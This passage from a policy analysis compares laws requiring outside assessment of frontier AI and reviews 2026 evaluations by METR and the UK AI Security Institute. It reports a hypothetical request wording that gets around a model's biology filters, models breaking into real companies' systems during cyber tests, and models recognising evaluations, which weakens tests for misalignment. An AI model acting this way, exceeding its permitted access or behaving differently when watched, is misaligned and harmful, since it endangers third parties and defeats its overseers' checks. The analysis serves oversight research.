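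The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the Commission deeper access to models than the other mandates provide, and it also imposes a strict duty to protect confidential information. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supported the draft's broad access powers.

The Code similarly requires companies to give the government more information than the public. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each new model, unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

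### One dangerous finding under each regime

Suppose Rowan, a developer large enough that all these rules apply to it, has a new model that can teach a trained biologist a difficult step in making a pathogen. Testers discover this with the model's filters off. They also find a way to word requests that gets the same help with the filters on. Customers and officials have good reason to know that the model is dangerous, but hardly anyone outside Rowan needs the wording, which would help an attacker until Rowan fixes the filters.

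In California, Rowan's staff may be the only people who run the tests. If Rowan releases the model, it must publish a summary of the results. It could leave out the wording and the biological details, but would find it harder to justify hiding the basic finding. The state gets no fuller account. The confidential summaries it receives cover risks from Rowan's internal use of the model, so they might not mention help that a customer could get from it.

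The Illinois auditor could read the whole finding in Rowan's test records, but her job is to decide whether Rowan followed the rules. If Rowan's framework allows the release and the published summary is accurate, she can report full compliance without mentioning pathogens. Rowan can also bind her to confidentiality. The Act's whistleblower rules protect employees who work on safety but probably not an outside auditor who warns the state, so she could know the model is dangerous and have no clear right to tell anyone.

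In Massachusetts, an outside evaluator would publish its own view of the biological risk, so the public would learn that it found real danger and whether it disagreed with Rowan's risk report. The evaluator could redact the wording, and the Attorney General would have no automatic right to see the redacted text, even to check whether Rowan had fixed the problem.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would get the IVO's full finding at the same time as Rowan, and the public would later get a redacted copy. If the IVO thought the danger was imminent, it would also have to tell the Secretary of Commerce. If the Secretary issued an emergency order, committees in Congress would receive a copy within three days. The Secretary would have to publish a final order, but not the provisional order before it.

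If Rowan were smaller and needed only the annual auditor, the finding would be passed on much as it is in Illinois. The bill allows an IVO to refer violations to the Attorney General and requires it to refer imminent danger, but gives the auditor no such power or duty.

Under the European Code, outside evaluators would normally have tested the model for biological risk before release. By the release date, Rowan would have to give the AI Office all the relevant results, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test and any other exchanges that matter for understanding the risk. The Office might well receive the dangerous wording itself. The public would see a high-level summary at most. Outside evaluators who found the wording after release could publish it, but Rowan could delay publication beyond the usual 30 business days if publishing would materially increase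 the risk.

The Code has two gaps. First, an American national security law might forbid Rowan to send the AI Office details about biological weapons, so the Office could receive the least information about the most dangerous findings. Second, the report is due when a model goes on the market. If Rowan shelves the model because of what it found, the Code sets no deadline for telling the Office, although Rowan may still have the weights on its servers.

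The IVO procedure handles a dangerous finding best because a small group learns everything, the government learns it immediately, and the public learns the conclusion without the dangerous details. Massachusetts could nearly match this by requiring evaluators to send their full reports to the Attorney General through a secure channel.

### When security conditions defeat the assessment

A developer can comply with the wording of an access clause and still make an assessment nearly useless. Suppose Rowan shows its Illinois auditors 6,000 pages of test records in a locked room, open for five eight-hour days, and forbids them to take notes or make copies. At three minutes a page, two auditors could read about 1,600 pages, and they would have to compare the dates and scores with Rowan's public statements from memory.

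The Illinois Act permits such restrictions and does not require them to be reasonable or the access to be timely. The auditors could plausibly argue that a few days without notes is not access to "all materials reasonably necessary", and the Attorney General that Rowan never had a proper audit. But the penalty clause does not list obstructing an auditor as a violation. A court might have to decide, perhaps long after the audit was due.

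The law firm Cooley advises companies preparing for the Illinois audit to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. There are legitimate reasons to do this, but a developer could also have its lawyers direct the most sensitive safety reviews and then claim privilege to withhold the results from the auditor. The Illinois Act doesn't mention privilege, so the extent of this problem is uncertain.

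Massachusetts would require security protocols to be reasonable, which would make Rowan's conditions easier to challenge. A ban on carrying weights out of the building would clearly pass, but a ban on writing down the date of a test probably would not. The FRONTIER Act's "narrowly tailored" standard for IVOs is stricter, and Rowan would have to show that each restriction protects a real secret without obstructing more of the work than necessary.

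The duty to report restrictions may matter more than either standard, because it works without a lawsuit. Rowan's IVO would have to tell the Under Secretary that it had seen only a quarter of the records, and it would risk its licence if it approved the safeguards anyway. Illinois has a weaker version of this duty, which requires the auditor to describe her methods and the information she reviewed, so a careful reader might notice how little she saw.

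The FRONTIER Act's annual auditor has less protection than the IVO but more than the auditor in Illinois, because the bill entitles her to timely access and Rowan could face daily fines for refusing it. The bill does not explicitly require her to report the limits on her work.

The European Code protects evaluators mainly through its terms on time, computing power and the privacy of their test runs, which prevent some of the obvious ways a developer could hinder them. But the Code requires the deepest kinds of access only where "appropriate", and a developer can argue that looking inside the model is not appropriate because of the risk of a leak.

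Brundage and colleagues suggest two further remedies. The first is an independent mediator who could settle access disputes quickly, so that a developer gains nothing by stalling. The second is for auditors to assume the worst about anything a company refuses to show them without a good reason, as established auditing standards already provide. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards." Although there are no such standards for AI safety, the requirement may still help because financial auditors have long experience with clients who hide their records. An Illinois auditor could rely on that practice and decline to conclude that Rowan substantially complied, though this would take some courage because Rowan also decides whether to hire her next year.

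Legislators who want deep access also need to make the assessors secure, but the American texts do little about this. They let developers impose protocols but do not explicitly require an auditor or evaluator to protect its own computers. The FRONTIER Act makes each IVO keep its full reports and supporting materials for at least five years, so an IVO with several clients would hold a detailed record of the weaknesses in some of the world's most capable models. The Under Secretary must set rules for submitting reports securely and could probably make strong security a condition of the licence, but the bill doesn't list strong security among the things an applicant's plan must cover.

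## What outside assessments so far show about whether the mandates can work

Legislators who require outside assessment assume that enough people can do the work, that they will be independent of developers, and that their methods would reveal a serious danger. Some evidence on these points comes from earlier audit laws and from outside assessments of several frontier models in 2026. The assessors were good at detecting dangerous hacking ability, but they could not rule out that a model might act against its developer's intentions. Almost all of the 2026 work was voluntary and done on terms the developer accepted, so it does not show what assessors could do with a legal right of access.

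### Earlier audit laws

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor check it for bias. The audit must be less than a year old and the employer must publish information about it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. The auditor mainly calculates how often the software recommends one group relative to another. If it recommends 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require an employer with a low ratio to change anything.

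For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, of 19 audits in the law's first six months. These low counts don't prove that employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. An employer with no audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be ignoring it, and outsiders can't tell which. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

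Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The scope problem mostly doesn't apply to frontier AI. A developer can't easily deny that it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or earned $500 million, and a regulator has only a handful of companies to watch. Enforcement could still be weak, because an attorney general who never reads the audit reports will miss violations, as the city agency did.

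Measurement will probably be harder under these mandates than in New York's audits of hiring systems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe problems with unreliable data, the groups that the audits cover and the ratio itself. They sell software for these audits, so they have an interest in the subject, but their complaints fit the observation in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city left auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. New York's auditors at least had an agreed statistic to calculate, and nobody has one for the risk that a model will help start an epidemic.

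The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent because it covers a small number of very large technology companies. It makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with the law. The Act's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Illinois lets a developer keep the same auditor indefinitely. It also lets the developer ignore the auditor's advice, whereas a platform that receives critical recommendations under the Act has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

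Legislators could copy these rules, but the European audits are weaker evidence that auditing makes a company safer. The auditor must decide whether a platform did enough about broad social dangers, and may give a favourable opinion because the safeguards are good or because the auditor is undemanding. These auditing firms also know more about company records than about what a frontier model can do.

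### METR's October review of Anthropic

The most informative assessments of 2026 came from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. Its October review of Anthropic resembles the adequacy assessments that Massachusetts and the FRONTIER Act would require.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. One section concerns misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, given its own tests and its experience with earlier models. It also argued that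 its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misbehaviour. It acknowledged that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions.

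Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt greatly weakens the favourable verdict. Suppose a reader initially sees a 10% chance that the risk is high, and reviewers correctly recognise a low risk 95% of the time. If reviewers would call a high risk low 60% of the time, their verdict of "low" reduces the reader's estimate only to about 7%. If they would make that mistake 5% of the time, it reduces the estimate to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the real error rate, and a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell the two situations apart. A law could require assessors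 to state which dangers their methods would probably have missed. The Massachusetts bill partly does this by making evaluators describe their methods.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report alone would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. This is good evidence for the rules in Illinois, Massachusetts and the FRONTIER Act that entitle assessors to unredacted documents. It also supports the Massachusetts requirement that evaluators judge how much the redactions matter.

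A verdict based on a model's limited capabilities goes out of date quickly. METR published its review on 20 October, three months after the period that Anthropic's report covered. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Under Illinois's annual schedule, the gap could be much longer.

The review shows that a few competent people with an unredacted document can identify the weak parts of a company's argument. An Illinois auditor has no duty to do this. The reviewers interviewed no one and ran no tests for the review, so it cannot show what a thorough assessment would have found.

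### What other access added

METR's other reviews of Anthropic suggest that more evidence can change an assessor's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The claim rested partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review had some effect even though Anthropic had no legal duty to respond.

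METR's own tests also have limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper bound on its abilities. Testers get some idea of a model's limits from the tasks it fails, so when it solves nearly all of them, they learn only that it can do at least that much. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks, which takes time that a mandate with a short deadline may not allow.

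METR therefore relied heavily on Anthropic for its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 in September. Its main sources included a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model for 10 business days, half the minimum that the European Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. A team working this way might not notice if a developer supplied misleading scores.

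In November METR published a much deeper investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger. Reviewers with less access might have missed this. The finding also matters for compliance audits, because an auditor who checks whether a company obeyed its own threshold must first decide whether a model crossed it, which can be a difficult technical judgement.

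The public learned the main conclusion but could not check it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable justification, since a faster race would add to the danger. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence, much of which METR says could be read in several ways.

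### Tests of hacking ability

Assessors can detect high risk more reliably when a model's success at a task is easy to recognise. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether two OpenAI models could break into its most difficult simulated company network. The network was hardened against attack and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of it without human help in every run that finished, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

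Interpreting this result requires no theory of the model's intentions, because the test checks only whether the model controls the network. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" under the company's own framework. If a law applied above a capability threshold, a test like this could measure whether a model had crossed it, without relying on the developer's word.

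The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and alert security staff at a real company might have stopped the models. A setup error also gave them more starting access than the institute had intended. Failures in such tests are less informative than successes, since a model might succeed with better tools or more attempts.

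The timing of these results shows how quickly an annual audit can go out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. An audit finished that March could have accurately reported that no model had beaten either network, but it would have been badly out of date by Christmas.

Testing without safeguards can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

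A private assessor made a similar mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. All four happened during tests that the assessor, an outside partner of Anthropic, had built. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

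Outside scrutiny also helped uncover the fourth incident. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 records of model activity, missed a group of records from tests with internet access. Its staff found them in August while collecting material to share with METR, which led them to the incident. They then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The incidents show that poor assessors can create problems as well as miss dangers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the hacking was best understood as a result of misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter. Still, a badly built test does make it harder to tell how far the model was at fault. Legislators could reduce this problem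 by setting minimum security standards for tests.

Models also increasingly show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR (2026) raised this concern in its March review of Claude Opus 4.6. In December, the UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a more serious problem for tests of misalignment than for tests of hacking, because a model may behave well because it suspects a test, but breaking into a network shows that it can do so whatever it suspects.

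Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes related work by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The answers differed little on average, but they tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones do not. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field does not really know how to solve this.

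### Independence in practice

METR has worked under very different terms, even with the same company.

| METR's work in 2026 | Developers' rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI agents used inside four companies, May | No right to approve the report | METR noted the redactions that mattered |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic could review and edit the summary | METR signed off on the final version |
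| Review of the misalignment argument, October | Anthropic could veto or redact | No redactions, and no conclusions changed |
| Investigation of AI research, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

The May report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot that was "not designed to provide robust accountability". The table also shows that formal rights poorly predict how much readers will see. Anthropic had a veto over the October misalignment review and did not use it, but removed far more in November under a narrower right. METR was free to disclose the November redactions, which was valuable because readers at least know how much they are missing.

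Anthropic began working more closely with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR staff company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Dario Amodei had proposed in September that every frontier company admit evaluators in this way.

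Critics doubt that evaluators can work alongside a company's staff and stay independent. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the plan was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators to make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. But he also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that without it a million documents are as useless as none. Rotating the evaluators inside each company might limit these friendships, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

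In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

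The point about authority is correct, and a statute would largely address it. The social ties are harder to fix, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have often worked or studied with the people who build them. But METR has published conclusions awkward for Anthropic, including its criticism of the staff survey and its doubts about the company's monitoring. This is evidence against the idea that METR is simply captured by the company, though it doesn't show what a more distant assessor would have added. METR also evaluated Mythos 5.1 without payment, which removed one reason to be lenient, but lawmakers can hardly rely on unpaid work for assessments that several companies need several times a year.

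Assessors also depend on employees who feel free to speak to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

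These accounts do not settle who was right. A company may have to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if they shared them with a trusted evaluator, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to punish unwelcome candour. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. The FRONTIER Act would entitle auditors and IVOs to speak to employees, but they would learn less from employees who are afraid to talk. Legislators could forbid retaliation against employees who answer an assessor's questions truthfully and follow agreed security rules. A developer would then have to object to a disclosure before the interview, when the assessor could still challenge the restriction.

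### Whether there are enough assessors

Finding qualified auditors may be the hardest part of making the mandates work. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. His standard may be too strict for a compliance audit, but it is reasonable for a full adequacy assessment.

A gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards shows why assessors need a range of skills. The company uses filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 these filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors. A biologist testing the public version of the model would have found the filters working. Finding the gap required tracing which conversations passed through the filters, which is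 closer to ordinary computer-security auditing. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and it is unclear whether an outside auditor would have found it.

Six people from METR now work with Anthropic. Teams of that size at five companies would need 30 people with the same rare skills, and the separate annual audits would need more. Nobody has published a reliable count of qualified assessors, so the size of the shortage is uncertain. Krywko's evidence on this point is mostly the judgement of people in the field, some of whom sell audits or run testing organisations. CalMatters' October report on evaluators found that lawmakers were still learning about the job, which is weak evidence of how many assessors exist.

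Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1, their lowest level of assurance, as the peak of current practice. They say higher levels will require rapid growth in the number of auditors, credible oversight of them, clear liability rules and more research into making AI systems easier to audit. They also want a waiting period before auditors can take jobs at AI companies or AI company employees can become auditors. This would protect independence but shrink the supply of assessors in the short run, because developers employ so many of the people with the necessary skills.

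A shortage of qualified evaluators can weaken a mandate without any change to the law. The European Code lets a developer rely on internal tests if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, and the FRONTIER Act's duty to hire an IVO would start only after the government had licensed one. Massachusetts has no such exemption, so developers there might hire whoever was available. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The warning is about design, not how often assessments fail, but a rushed mandate could produce all three problems. An inexperienced team would probably repeat the developer's own tests, because designing better ones takes more skill, and the developer could then advertise that an independent expert had approved its model.
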